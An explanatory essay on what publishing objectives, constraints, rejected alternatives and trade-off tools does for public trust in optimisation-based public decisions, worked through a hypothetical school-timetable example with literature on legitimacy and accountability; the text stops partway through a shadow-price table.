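# Transparency in optimisation-based public decisions: what publishing objectives, constraints and interactive tools does for public trust

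## What is an optimisation-based public decision, and what can be disclosed about it?

Mathematical optimisation is a way of choosing among many options by computer. People write down what makes one option better than another and which options are not allowed, and a program searches the allowed options for the best one. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) dates its rise to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union worked on problems from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Public bodies now use it to set school start times, draw attendance boundaries (the lines that show which public school serves each address), route buses and allocate donated organs.

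In an optimisation-based public decision, an algorithm searches for the options that score best on stated goals within stated limits, and either picks one or draws up a shortlist for officials to choose from. San Francisco's school district used an interactive optimisation tool in 2021 to reset the start times of all 133 of its schools. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* credits the change with saving more than $5 million a year in transport. Boston had tried to change its start times this way a few years earlier but held its plan back after some families protested, as Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin report in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019).

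Optimisation-based decisions are unusual because someone has to write down the goals and limits. A council that sets a timetable this way has a formula it could publish, along with much else, whereas haggling may leave no record of what the council valued. Evidence is uneven on whether publishing this material would lead residents to trust the decision more, take more part in it or find it easier to challenge. Most experiments on disclosure and trust concern predictions or the refusal of a single applicant, while most of what researchers know about optimisation comes from case studies.

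### A town with three timetables

A hypothetical town, whose figures are all invented, needs a new school timetable. The town can save money by having each bus serve several schools in turn. The schools must then start and finish at different times, so some children get out late (after 4 p.m.). After a search, the town's officials have three candidate timetables.

| Timetable | Yearly cost | Children sent home late |
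|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 900 |
| B | $11 million | 500 |
| C | $13 million | 200 |

The decision variables are the things the town can set, in this case the start time of each school. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, work with ten San Francisco schools, each of which can start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Even these ten schools have 59,049 possible timetables (3¹⁰), too many for a parent or an official to compare by hand.

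The objective is the formula that scores each option, and the search makes the score as small or as large as possible. Suppose the town wants as few late children as possible. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, such as a school's capacity or a budget cap, and an option is feasible if it meets every constraint. Write x for a timetable, L(x) for the number of children it sends home late and C(x) for its cost in millions of dollars. Under a $12 million cap, the town's problem is then:

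minimise L(x), subject to C(x) ≤ 12

Real models are longer but not much harder to understand. In *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, Bertsimas and Delarue describe a model for assigning students to schools, which they tested on a Boston summer programme for children with special needs. It has a yes-or-no variable for every pairing of a student with a school. The objective adds up a cost for each placement and a cost for each classroom staffed. The constraints require that every student gets exactly one school, the students fit into the staffed classrooms, and no school staffs more classrooms than it has. With ten schools and 3,500 students, there are 35,000 yes-or-no variables, too many to set without a computer.

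Timetable C breaks the town's $12 million cap, so the search chooses between A and B and returns B, which sends fewer children home late. If the cap were $10.5 million, only A would be feasible, and if it were $13 million, C would win. The software, data and objective are the same each time, so the cap alone determines whether 900, 500 or 200 children go home late. Mathematics can't supply that cap. Someone has to decide how much public money it is worth spending to get children home earlier, which is a political choice even if it enters the model as one line in a settings file. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) explicitly describes limits of this sort as a way to impose preferences.

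All three timetables are Pareto-optimal, meaning that each is feasible (leaving the cap aside) and that no other option improves on it for one goal without doing worse on another. Moving from A to B means 400 fewer children get home late and costs $1 million. Moving from B to C spares another 300 children and costs a further $2 million. A fourth timetable that cost $12 million and sent 600 children home late would not be Pareto-optimal, because B costs less and sends fewer children home late. Optimisation can rule out options like the fourth, but choosing among the Pareto-optimal ones falls to a human decision-maker with more or less subjective preferences, as Jakob and Blume write in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2014).

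Limits can also rule out every option. If the town insisted on spending at most $10.5 million and sending at most 600 children home late, no timetable would meet both limits. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on drawing school zones, reports that people's ideal constraints often have this effect, and that somebody must then work out which constraints can be relaxed, possibly over others' objections.

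The town could use weights instead of a cap. A weight sets how much one goal counts against another in an objective with several goals. Suppose the town scores each timetable by its cost plus a fixed charge for every late child, and picks the one with the lowest total. It picks A if the charge is below $2,500 per child, B if it is between $2,500 and about $6,670, and C if it is higher. The weight is as political as the cap, but harder to interpret because its size means nothing without the units.

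A less obvious defect of weights is that they can miss some Pareto-optimal options. Suppose B sent 700 children home late instead of 500. It would still be Pareto-optimal, and a $12 million cap would still select it, but no charge per child would. A would win at any charge up to about $4,290, and C at any charge above that. Jakob and Blume call this a serious drawback of weighted sums. A council that published its best timetable for each of twenty weights could therefore unintentionally leave out a good compromise. Raising a cap step by step avoids this problem, and *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) notes that systematically varying the limits can trace the whole set of Pareto-optimal options.

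Jakob and Blume also suggest that people who know a field find limits easier to set than weights, because limits use units they already know. Parents may not think in terms of either. Drossman and colleagues give "my kid's school shouldn't start before 8:30" as a typical parent's statement, and turning that into a formula takes some back-and-forth.

"Optimal" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be the solution to some optimisation problem if someone chooses the objective and constraints to suit it. An official who had privately settled on C could set the cap at $13 million and truthfully announce that the computer had found C to be optimal, but residents would not learn from this why C was a good idea.

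### Why optimisation differs from prediction

Much of the argument about algorithms in government concerns prediction, typically a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or a borrower is to repay. In *Explainable Optimization*, Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) argue that optimisation needs explaining even more than prediction does, because it concerns what should be done rather than what might happen.

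Institutions often make a prediction and then use it to make a decision. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) separates these two steps. For example, a bank with ten loans and a hundred applicants might estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, then lend to the ten with the highest. An applicant's estimated chance doesn't depend on the other ninety-nine applicants, but whether she gets a loan does, because there are only ten loans.

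The same predictions can also lead to different decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, and compared allocation rules that used equally accurate risk estimates. Giving places to the patients who would gain most produced 18–25% more benefit than serving everyone above a risk threshold until the places ran out. Ferzana built the simulation to make this point, so the percentages are weak evidence about real hospitals. The underlying logic does not depend on them, because giving a scarce place to one patient denies it to another.

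In the invented town the dependence goes further, since there is no ranking. Suppose a girl's school finishes at 4:15 under timetable B. It may have the late slot because its buses must first serve a school across town, rather than because of anything about her or her own school. If the other school's slot changed, hers might change too, so a truthful explanation of why she gets home so late has to mention other people's children.

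### What a public body can disclose

The table runs roughly from the least disclosure to the most, with timetable B and the $12 million cap as the decision.

| What the public body discloses | What that would be in the town | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| The use of an algorithm | "A search program shortlisted the timetables" | A journalist, who now knows to ask for more |
| The objective and weights | Fewest late children; no other goal scores | A resident who wants to know what counted |
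| The constraints | The $12 million cap; one start time per school | An elected official, who can ask who set the cap |
| The data | Pupil numbers, bus travel times, the 4 p.m. cut-off | A journalist or researcher looking for errors |
| The code | The search program itself | A court's expert, who can rerun it |
| The rejected alternatives | A and C, with their costs and late children | Officials before a vote; a resident who prefers C |
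| The reason for one person's outcome | "Your school's buses serve another school first" | A resident, or a court that hears her appeal |
| A trade-off tool | A web page on which anyone can move the cap | Officials and residents, while the choice is still open |

The order is only approximate, because how much a disclosure tells someone depends on who that someone is. Aydın and colleagues distinguish four audiences. The owner of a model wants to know whether it captures the problem, and the staff who operate it want to know whether the plan will survive a bad day. Regulators and auditors ask for proof that it obeyed the rules. The people affected ask why they got what they got and what would change it. Specialists have long relied on figures such as the shadow price, which is roughly what the objective would gain if a constraint loosened by one unit. That is useful to an analyst and, as Aydın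 and colleagues observe, communicates very little to a nurse who is questioning her shift. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) is blunter and holds that handing over the model without extensive explanation is certainly not enough to build trust or promote accountability. Both are arguments by specialists rather than measurements, though it is hard to picture the parent who would settle the matter by reading source code. (Code does get published: Bertsimas and colleagues put their bus-routing program online.)

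Rejected alternatives probably deserve more attention than they get. A resident who learns only that B costs $11 million and sends 500 children home late cannot tell whether that is good. If she also sees A and C, she can tell that another $2 million would have spared 300 children, and she can raise that at a meeting. She can now ask "why B and not C?" An answer that compares the chosen option with the one a person expected or wanted is called a contrastive explanation.

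Even if the town published its formula, data, code and alternatives in full, it might still not explain why the cap is $12 million. Those documents record how the town reached its decision, which is different from the rationale, the reasons officials give for it. The rationale for the cap exists only if someone writes it down. *"Just" accuracy?* makes the related argument that, even where nobody can explain the inner workings of a prediction used to allocate medical resources, the institution still owes patients an explanation of how it distributed the care.

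A trade-off tool is an interactive map, dashboard or spreadsheet that shows how the options change when someone changes the goals or constraints. Unlike the other disclosures, people can use it before a decision is made. School district leaders in San Francisco used one to explore thousands of near-optimal schedules instead of receiving a single recommendation, according to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research.

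Courts start instead from one person's case. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Union gives people a right to contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone. The United States has no general right to an explanation, although lenders there must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Such rules suit decisions about one person, such as a refused loan, better than decisions that affect a whole town, such as a timetable.

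### Trust, trustworthiness, legitimacy and contestation

Advocates of disclosure tend to promise several benefits at once, four of which need separate definitions. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a public body or its decision, and researchers usually measure it by survey. Trustworthiness is whether the body or the decision deserves that reliance. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body had the right to decide as it did, even when they dislike the result. Contestation is the act of challenging a decision or its rules by complaint, appeal, protest, lawsuit or vote.

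These can move in opposite directions. Suppose the town's bus travel times are wrong and timetable B really sends 700 children home late. An attractive leaflet about B might raise trust without improving the timetable. Publishing the travel times might let a local journalist find the mistake, and trust would fall, as it should. If we judged both only by a survey of trust, we would count the leaflet as a success and publishing the data as a failure.

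Legitimacy can likewise differ from approval. A father whose son is among the 500 may hate timetable B but accept that the council was entitled to choose it, while his neighbour may be delighted with B but outraged that officials fixed the cap in a closed meeting. Complaints are even harder to interpret. They may rise after a disclosure because people are angrier or because they now know what to complain about. If few people complain, they may be content, or they may not know that a program was involved.

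Aydın and colleagues aim for trust calibration, meaning reliance that matches what a system can do. They warn that people may trust an output too much when it agrees with their existing beliefs, and too little after one bad result. They therefore propose measuring perceived fairness and contestability separately from trust, and measuring how often people catch errors in flawed recommendations. They call for research and present no new data.

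*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) reports a small user study that compared a new method of explaining optimised solutions with an earlier one on two test problems, and asked people to rate several qualities separately. On one problem, the new explanations scored far higher both for satisfaction (3.58 against 2.38) and for giving people what they needed to decide whether to complain (3.58 against 2.48). On the other, they scored slightly lower for satisfaction (2.73 against 2.85) but higher for deciding whether to complain (3.18 against 2.75). With only about twenty people in each group, this split between the two ratings could easily be chance. The item on trustworthiness also recorded an opinion, which was whether people felt that the explanations let them know how trustworthy the model was. To find out whether people judged this correctly,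 the researchers would have had to give some of them a faulty model and count how many noticed.

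## Why might publishing the objective raise trust, and why might it lower it?

Suppose the town's council publishes timetable B online, with its objective (as few late children as possible), the $12 million cap and the two rejected timetables. A mother whose son will get home late reads it. Political scientists, lawyers and health ethicists have given reasons to expect her trust in the council to rise, and reasons to expect it to fall. Their arguments are theoretical, and most were made about parliaments, courts or health budgets, so they apply to an optimised timetable only by analogy.

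### Fair procedures

Social psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people accept a decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair, even after accounting for what the decision was. In *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, the political scientists de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) derive two ways openness could help. First, people cannot judge a procedure they cannot see, so a council with a fair procedure gains by showing it. Second, people see openness as part of fairness, and a council that explains itself treats residents with respect.

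Showing the procedure helps only if it still looks fair once people see it. Researchers have found that people care about impartiality, respectful treatment and a chance to be heard. A computer search looks impartial because it counts every late child the same and nobody can lobby it, but it also gives people no chance to make their case. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that if people see openness as fair in itself, a council can get this benefit merely by appearing open.

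They also describe two routes that don't depend on fairness. In the first, residents have handed timetabling to a council they can't watch and may suspect it of laziness or favouritism. Letting them watch should reduce that suspicion. On this view, the council's stated reasons do little to help, because anyone can make up a good reason afterwards. The second route comes from theorists of deliberative democracy, who are more hopeful about reasons. The mother might become convinced that $13 million is too much to spend on a timetable, or at least come to respect the people who think so. Either change would make B easier for her to accept.

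### Publishing the process or the reasons

What the council should publish depends on which of these routes is right. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes transparency in process, which lets people see the discussions and bargaining that lead to a decision, from transparency in rationale, which gives them the decision and the facts and reasons behind it but keeps the bargaining private. De Fine Licht and Naurin give the Swedish parliament as an example of the second, since the parties usually settle votes behind closed doors and then defend them in open debate.

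*Political representation* (2006) reports a talk in which Mansbridge asked for less openness about process and more about reasons, so that representatives can negotiate and think aloud. This makes some sense, because people behave differently when watched. After television cameras entered the meetings of the European Union's ministers, the former commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that attendees were gaining weight because they now held long private lunches beforehand. De Fine Licht and Naurin, who recount this remark, add that Sweden's strong laws on public access to documents have encouraged officials to settle things orally. If residents expect councillors to perform for the cameras, they may also discount what the councillors say on camera.

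But a council that publishes only its reasons can choose which reasons to publish. Information from a reporter or a whistle-blower is harder for the council to control, though it is more likely to embarrass the council than to win it support.

A published objective belongs partly to each of Mansbridge's categories, because it records what the program did and also gives a reason for the result. The program chose B over A because B sends 400 fewer children home late. This reason is harder to fake than one in a press release, since an outsider with the data can rerun the search and check whether it selects B. But the objective doesn't explain the $12 million cap, which the councillors may have settled in private. On Mansbridge's view, the council should add a paragraph defending the cap but need not make the discussion public. *Does transparency generate legitimacy* reports experiments with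 invented school decisions that lend this view some support.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Health ethicists have worked out in more detail what giving reasons should involve. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a framework called accountability for reasonableness, for decisions about which treatments a health system will pay for. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues roughly as follows:

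1. Health systems have limited budgets, so they must sometimes refuse people treatments that would help them.
2. Reasonable people disagree about the principles for doing this, such as how much priority the worst-off should get.
3. Some countries set up national commissions to state the principles, but what these produced was too general and unclear to be much use.
4. People who disagree about principles can still agree on a fair process.
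5. A refusal that comes out of a fair process is therefore legitimate, even to those who lose by it.

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update under the same title, set four conditions for such a process. Publicity means that the council publishes the grounds for its decision. Relevance means that the people with a stake in the decision can agree that those grounds are relevant. Children's sleep and the need to pay teachers would qualify, but the convenience of a councillor's own street would not. Appeal means that the council reconsiders when someone brings new evidence or a new argument, for instance that its bus travel times are wrong. Enforcement means that somebody makes sure the council meets the other three conditions.

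Publishing the objective meets only part of the publicity condition, so a council that cites Daniels and Sabin to defend a formula on a web page has adopted a small part of their proposal. The fourth step in the argument is probably the weakest, because people can disagree about process too. Daniels mentions a study of two hospital-technology committees in which a lone lay member was less effective than three together, so parents might well argue over how many of them should sit on the panel that hears appeals.

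The framework also fits optimisation imperfectly. Daniels presents it as a middle way in which officials need not state their principles in advance and can develop their reasons as real cases arise, but a search can't start until somebody has fixed an objective and limits. On the other hand, an analyst can change the cap and run the search again, so the resulting timetable is easier to revise after an appeal than one drawn up by hand.

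Daniels and Sabin describe their claims for *accountability for reasonableness* as normative, but they also suggest that people will find decisions more acceptable if they can see the reasons, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work*, a plan for evaluating the framework in the English health service. A survey could refute the suggestion about acceptability but not the ethical argument. The council may have treated the mother fairly even if she reads everything, appeals, loses and is still furious.

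The relevance condition depends on whose standards decide whether a reason is good enough. Giving reasons becomes a formality if the council applies its own standards, but if each resident's standards decide, any one objector can veto any timetable. Political philosophers such as John Rawls address this problem with the idea of public reason, which holds that the rules that bind everyone should rest on grounds all reasonable people could accept, and not on one group's religion or contested doctrine. This restricts complaints as well as decisions. If a school had always had the best slot because its head knew the right people, a family at that school could not reasonably object when the search took the slot away.

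Public reason probably rules out very few timetables, though. Nearly everyone accepts that money and children's afternoons both matter, and A, B and C are all compatible with that. The council can use public reason to work out what kind of reason to publish for the $12 million cap, but not whether $12 million is the right amount.

### The case for leaving aims unstated

All these arguments assume that the council has aims it could publish, but it may have only a compromise between members with different aims. One councillor might vote for a $12 million cap because she thinks late finishes harm children, and another because he fears the alternative is a $13 million cap.

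Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls deals of this kind incompletely theorised agreements and argues that a legal system depends on them. People may support protecting endangered species out of duty to nature, to keep ecosystems stable, or in the hope of new medicines, and they can pass a law without agreeing on the reason. Legislators also agree that a regulation should be "feasible" and leave others to work out what that means. Such agreements let busy people reach decisions and avoid attacking one another's deepest commitments unnecessarily. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, then a US Supreme Court justice, on why the federal Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme. Breyer said that good arguments pointed in opposite directions, and that anyone who doubted this should rank all crimes by how much punishment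 they deserve and compare lists with friends. Someone who sets the weights in an objective has to make a similar list, with numbers.

The economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller warn in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020) that having to make objectives explicit for automated decisions may expose trade-offs that nobody had previously spelled out. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Coyle adds that politicians can often compromise because nobody makes them say what a policy is ultimately for. For example, they can write clear rules for emergency business loans even though some of them want to save jobs and others want the money back. To automate the loans, someone has to choose between those aims or put a weight on each. Publishing that choice may reopen the argument that the compromise had let the politicians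 avoid.

Coyle's main example is the algorithm that set British school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. It gave most weight to matching each school's past results, so it marked down strong pupils at schools with weak records. It exempted small classes, which mostly helped private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used teachers' predictions instead. The government's aim was to prevent grade inflation, which Coyle argues was bound to conflict with fairness to individual pupils. But the case seems to give little support for keeping objectives vague, because the government hadn't stated its aim beforehand, and Coyle herself says statisticians might have warned of the consequences if it had.

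A more general problem with keeping an optimisation-based decision vague is that the program requires a number. If the councillors agree only that the timetable should be "affordable", somebody still has to choose a cost cap, and that may be an unelected analyst. Sunstein notices the same problem with "feasible" regulation, where the people who specify what that means were never party to the agreement. The town will therefore have a precise cap whether or not residents get to see it.

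Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism and Intuitionism*, gives a reason to publish the weights in an objective. Badano criticises accountability for reasonableness, an approach that admits many relevant considerations but gives no rule for weighing them. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which recommends treatments for public funding, has balanced cost-effectiveness against the severity of a disease, priority for disadvantaged groups and benefits at the end of life, among other considerations. When these conflict, officials have to rely on intuition, which they can't fully explain. Badano follows Rawls in arguing that habit and vested interests can then determine the outcome without anyone noticing. If the weights are published, people can see them and object to any they think are wrong.

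Officials who value vagueness can keep some of it by asking the program for a shortlist and making the choice themselves, although Coyle's Brookings essay assumes that they must give it a precise objective. The councillors could then all vote for B for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein admires. But they could not easily hide what they gave up by choosing B. Once C is public, anyone can calculate that the council declined to pay about $6,670 a year for each additional child it could have spared a late finish.

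This sort of arithmetic might lower trust. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that transparency works less well where a decision involves trade-offs over life, death or well-being. Psychologists use the term taboo trade-off for an exchange between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. Public bodies routinely make such exchanges but seldom publish the rate of exchange. Organ allocation would be a much harder case than a school timetable, though a parent may disagree after reading that a year of her son's afternoons wasn't worth $6,670.

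Residents could also object to the objective itself. Badano argues that it is unfair to make individuals bear heavy losses only to improve the total for a group. An objective that counts late children can do this, because it would keep one child out until 6 p.m. to get two others home at 3:55 instead of 4:05. A parent might spot this by reading the objective, but probably not by seeing only the finished timetable.

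### Whether more trust is the right aim

A fall in trust can be the right response to disclosure, for example if a journalist found that the town's bus travel times were wrong. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate about trust is often unconnected to any debate about trustworthiness. She thinks accountability should help people place or refuse trust intelligently.

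In *A Point of View*, O'Neill adds that transparency and accountability can make it harder, as well as easier, to tell who is trustworthy. The council could bury the cap in four hundred pages of bus data. O'Neill also thinks opinion polls are a poor guide, because they collect generic attitudes. If a pollster asked the mother how much she trusts the council, her answer would probably reflect her views of rubbish collection and parking as well as the timetable.

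Still, the council has to care what people think of it. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that people are more likely to comply voluntarily with decisions they regard as legitimate, and a sound timetable does little good if parents won't accept it. Coyle wants institutions to become trustworthy before they hand decisions to machines, and calls it naive to expect forced openness about objectives to resolve conflicts where people already distrust the police or the welfare office. Coyle may well be right about the conflicts, but it is hard to see how residents would know that an institution had become trustworthy if it told them nothing.

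### Seeing without being able to act

The mother may understand everything on the page and still be unable to do anything about it. *Seeing without knowing*, an article by Ananny and Crawford, argues that being able to see into a system is not enough to govern it. Somebody also has to look, understand what they see and have some way to act on it, and the people in charge have to care about being exposed. If they don't, disclosure may only make everyone more cynical. *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience.

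De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that disclosing how a decision was made could do harm when people can't influence it. Someone who learns exactly how a decision went against her, and that she can't change it, may feel more powerless than someone who never knew. They cite research in which people reacted worse to having a say with little influence than to having no say at all.

But people other than the mother may have influence, and it may come later. A reporter might take up the story, or a candidate might campaign on it at the next election. Publication can also limit what officials can do later. De Fine Licht and Naurin recount how western European governments made grand statements about European unity after the Berlin Wall fell. Ten years later, by their account, those governments were reluctant to admit eastern countries to the European Union but had to, because refusing would have made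 them look like hypocrites. Similarly, a council that has announced it wants as few children as possible to be late may find it awkward to cut the bus budget the following year.

### Four predictions

These arguments suggest four different answers to what happens when the council publishes its page.

| Prediction | Why it might be true | What a survey in the town would find |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure raises trust generally | People value a fair process and good reasons, whatever they get | Trust rises among families with early and late finishes alike |
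| Disclosure raises trust only among winners | People think a process is fair if it favours them | Trust rises only among families whose children get home early |
| Disclosure lowers trust when it reveals painful trade-offs | People dislike seeing a price on children's well-being | Trust falls if the page shows what C would have cost, but not if it shows B alone |
| Disclosure does nothing without influence over the result | Information is little use to people who can't act on it | Trust changes if the page appears before the vote with a way to object, but not if it appears afterwards |

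None of the theorists above argues that only winners respond. Someone who doubted the psychologists, and thought that people talk about procedure but care about results, would expect it. The other predictions can be true together, since a page might reassure most readers about the process and still appal them with the trade-off it reveals.

To tell the predictions apart, a researcher would have to know who won and who lost, show the rejected options to only some people, and vary whether anyone can still change the outcome. Average trust can be misleading, because if trust rose by ten points among half the residents and fell by ten among the other half, the average would stay the same and it would look as though nobody's trust had changed.

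## What do a published objective and its constraints reveal, and what do they leave hidden?

Readers of a published objective may learn less than they think about what the council valued, and even a fully accurate formula can mislead them. Most arguments for publishing an objective assume that readers can learn those values from it. The evidence that they may not comes mostly from arithmetic, small constructed examples and computer experiments, so it shows what residents could learn from a disclosure but not how they would react to it.

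### Weights mean nothing without units

Suppose the town's council drops its $12 million cap and uses weights instead. Write w for the weight on cost, a number between 0 and 1. The search picks the timetable with the lowest score:

score = w × (cost in millions of dollars) + (1 − w) × (late children in hundreds)

With equal weights (w = 0.5), timetable A scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. The table gives the other scores, and its last row counts late children in thousands instead of hundreds.

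| Weight on cost | Late children counted in | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hundreds | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 | C |
| 0.7 | hundreds | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 | B |
| 0.9 | hundreds | 9.9 | 10.4 | 11.9 | A |
| 0.5 | thousands | 5.45 | 5.75 | 6.6 | A |

If the council set the weight at 0.5, it could truthfully announce that it had weighted money and children's afternoons equally. But the same weight could produce either the most expensive timetable or the cheapest, depending on whether an analyst counted children in hundreds or thousands.

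If a model measures cost in money and emissions in tons, giving each a weight of 1 can let one goal dominate the other. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes software for catching mistakes in optimisation models written by language models, includes this as an example.

The council could avoid the ambiguity by publishing an exchange rate between dollars and late finishes. If children are counted in hundreds, equal weights treat $1 million as equivalent to 100 late children, so the council would pay up to $10,000 a year to spare one child a late finish. If they are counted in thousands, it would pay up to $1,000. A weight of 0.7 on cost, with children in hundreds, gives about $4,290. Parents can debate whether $1,000 is too little more easily than whether 0.5 is the right weight.

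Analysts usually deal with units by normalisation, which means rescaling each goal to a common range before applying the weights. *A bi-objective optimization model to plan vaccination campaigns* (2023) uses a standard formula:

f* = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here f is an option's value on one goal, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest values. A scores 0 on cost, B scores 0.33 and C scores 1. For late children, the scores are 1 for A, 0.43 for B and 0 for C. With equal weights, B is the best option because it has the lowest combined score, 0.38, compared with 0.5 for both A and C.

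The result no longer depends on whether the analyst counts in hundreds or thousands, but it now depends on the range of options. Suppose someone adds timetable D, which costs $20 million and sends 100 children home late. Hardly anyone would choose D, but it widens the gap between the lowest and highest cost from $3 million to $10 million, so the $2 million difference between B and C now looks small. With the same equal weights, C wins with 0.21 against 0.30 for B. An official who wanted C could get it by adding an option like D, and residents who saw only the weights wouldn't notice. Some other formulas don't solve the original problem. *The Weights can be Harmful* (2022) describes one that rescales every goal to between 0 and 1, but the goal with the larger numbers still dominates.

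The British government's guide for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns against setting weights by importance alone. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but should give it little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. The guide recommends swing weights, for which people judge how much the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion matters. In the town, parents could compare the difference of 700 late children between A and C with the difference of $3 million.

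### Where else value choices enter a model

Someone has to express a goal as a formula before anyone can weight it. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for a living. Clients' first descriptions of a problem were often vague or even contradictory, and the modellers worked out the goals and limits over many meetings. A published formula shows the goals and limits they settled on, but not the alternatives they dropped.

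One choice is whether to treat something as a goal or as a constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport: hiring companies that maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or running an agency that maximises access within a budget. Both take money and access into account, but the companies have no reason to provide more than the minimum access. Suppose the town minimised cost and allowed at most 600 late children. B would still be chosen over A and C. But if another timetable cost $10.9 million and sent 600 children home late, the search would select it over B, making 100 more children late to save $100,000, because reducing the number below 600 would not affect the choice.

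How a goal is measured can matter as much. Suppose 300 of the 500 late children under B finish after 4:30, but only 150 of the 900 under A do. If the council defined "late" as after 4:30, A would beat B on both cost and lateness. Laufer and colleagues describe a more serious case, an algorithm used on 200 million Americans a year to decide who gets extra medical help. It predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because Black patients had historically received less access to care, the algorithm recommended too few of them for extra help.

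The assumptions and the baseline also involve choices. For *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*, Guan, Mangat and colleagues (2025) worked with Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools in North Carolina and took their weights from a community survey. Their model assumes that students attend the school their address assigns them to, though about a third of the district's students go elsewhere. It also limits how much further each student may travel than under the existing boundaries. If the limit were 50%, a student who now travels two miles could travel up to three, and one who now travels eight could travel up to twelve. This protects people from sudden change, but it also carries forward inequalities from boundaries that the district had not modernised for over 30 years.

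The search can't choose an option that someone has already excluded. The San Francisco model described earlier allows only three start times, and 8:15 isn't one of them, so it can't give that time to a parent who wants it. Some boundary models fix in advance which primary schools feed which secondary schools, which makes the search faster. Guan and colleagues instead let the search choose these links. British officials can also exclude options before weighing them. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* describes setting a minimum score on each criterion for this purpose. A minimum may be sensible, but residents who see only the options that meet it can't judge whether it is.

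Even a complete formula may not show how a plan would affect people. *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools* (2023) minimises segregation while limiting travel times and class sizes. Nearly 20% of students would have to change schools, which a parent could not work out from the objective.

### When the solver makes the choice

Many real problems are too large to solve exactly, so analysts break them into pieces, use shortcuts that find a good answer quickly, or stop the search early. *Shareability Network Based Decomposition Approach for Solving Large-scale Single School Routing Problems* (2020), which tests a way of routing school buses, gave its solver at most six hours. When a solver stops early, analysts can usually report the best option it has found and a limit on how much better any other could be. If the town's solver stopped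 at B, the council might truthfully say that no timetable under the cap could spare more than another 30 children. Without that limit, officials could call a timetable optimal when it is far from the best.

Several options may also tie for the best score. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, imagine a school with three places left and five applicants, including twins who will only come together. The school can fill its places with the twins and any one of the others, or with the three others. Two leading commercial solvers, on their default settings, always chose the three others, whatever order the researchers entered the applicants in, although the objective (fill as many places as possible) gave no reason to prefer them. A lottery could give every child the same 60% chance by admitting the three others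 together with a probability of 40%, and each of the three groups that include the twins with a probability of 20%.

This matters more in kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, tested 25 pools drawn from the records of an American exchange, each with 200 patient-donor pairs. An ordinary solver left some pairs out in almost every run. A lottery among the solutions with the most transplants gave these pairs about a one-in-five chance of being included. Shuffling the order of the variables before each run did nearly as well and was easier to set up. These were computer experiments, but they suggest that publishing "we maximise transplants" would leave out how the solver chooses among solutions with equally many transplants, which patients would want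 to know because it can affect their chances.

Even more can stay hidden when several options score almost equally well. In *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025) construct a problem in which the best option scores 100 on the main goal and 1 on a goal the model leaves out, while another option scores 99 and 100. The search returns the first, though most people would probably prefer the second. In the town, a timetable with 505 late children might keep many more siblings on the same schedule than B does, but nobody would find out unless the council also asked for near-optimal options. Viens and colleagues suggest listing such options and letting someone, such as a regulator, rank them on whatever the model omitted.

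### What a constraint costs

The most useful thing to publish about a constraint may be its shadow price, the gain from loosening it by one unit. In the town's original problem, V(b) is the smallest number of children that any timetable can leave with a late finish under a cap of b million dollars. Raising the town's cap from $12 million to $13 million would therefore spare V(12) − V(13) = 500 − 200 = 300 children a late finish.

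| Cap | Timetable chosen | Late children | Children spared by raising the cap $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | A | 900 | 400 |
| $11 million | B | 500 | 0 |
| $12 million | B | 500 | 300 |

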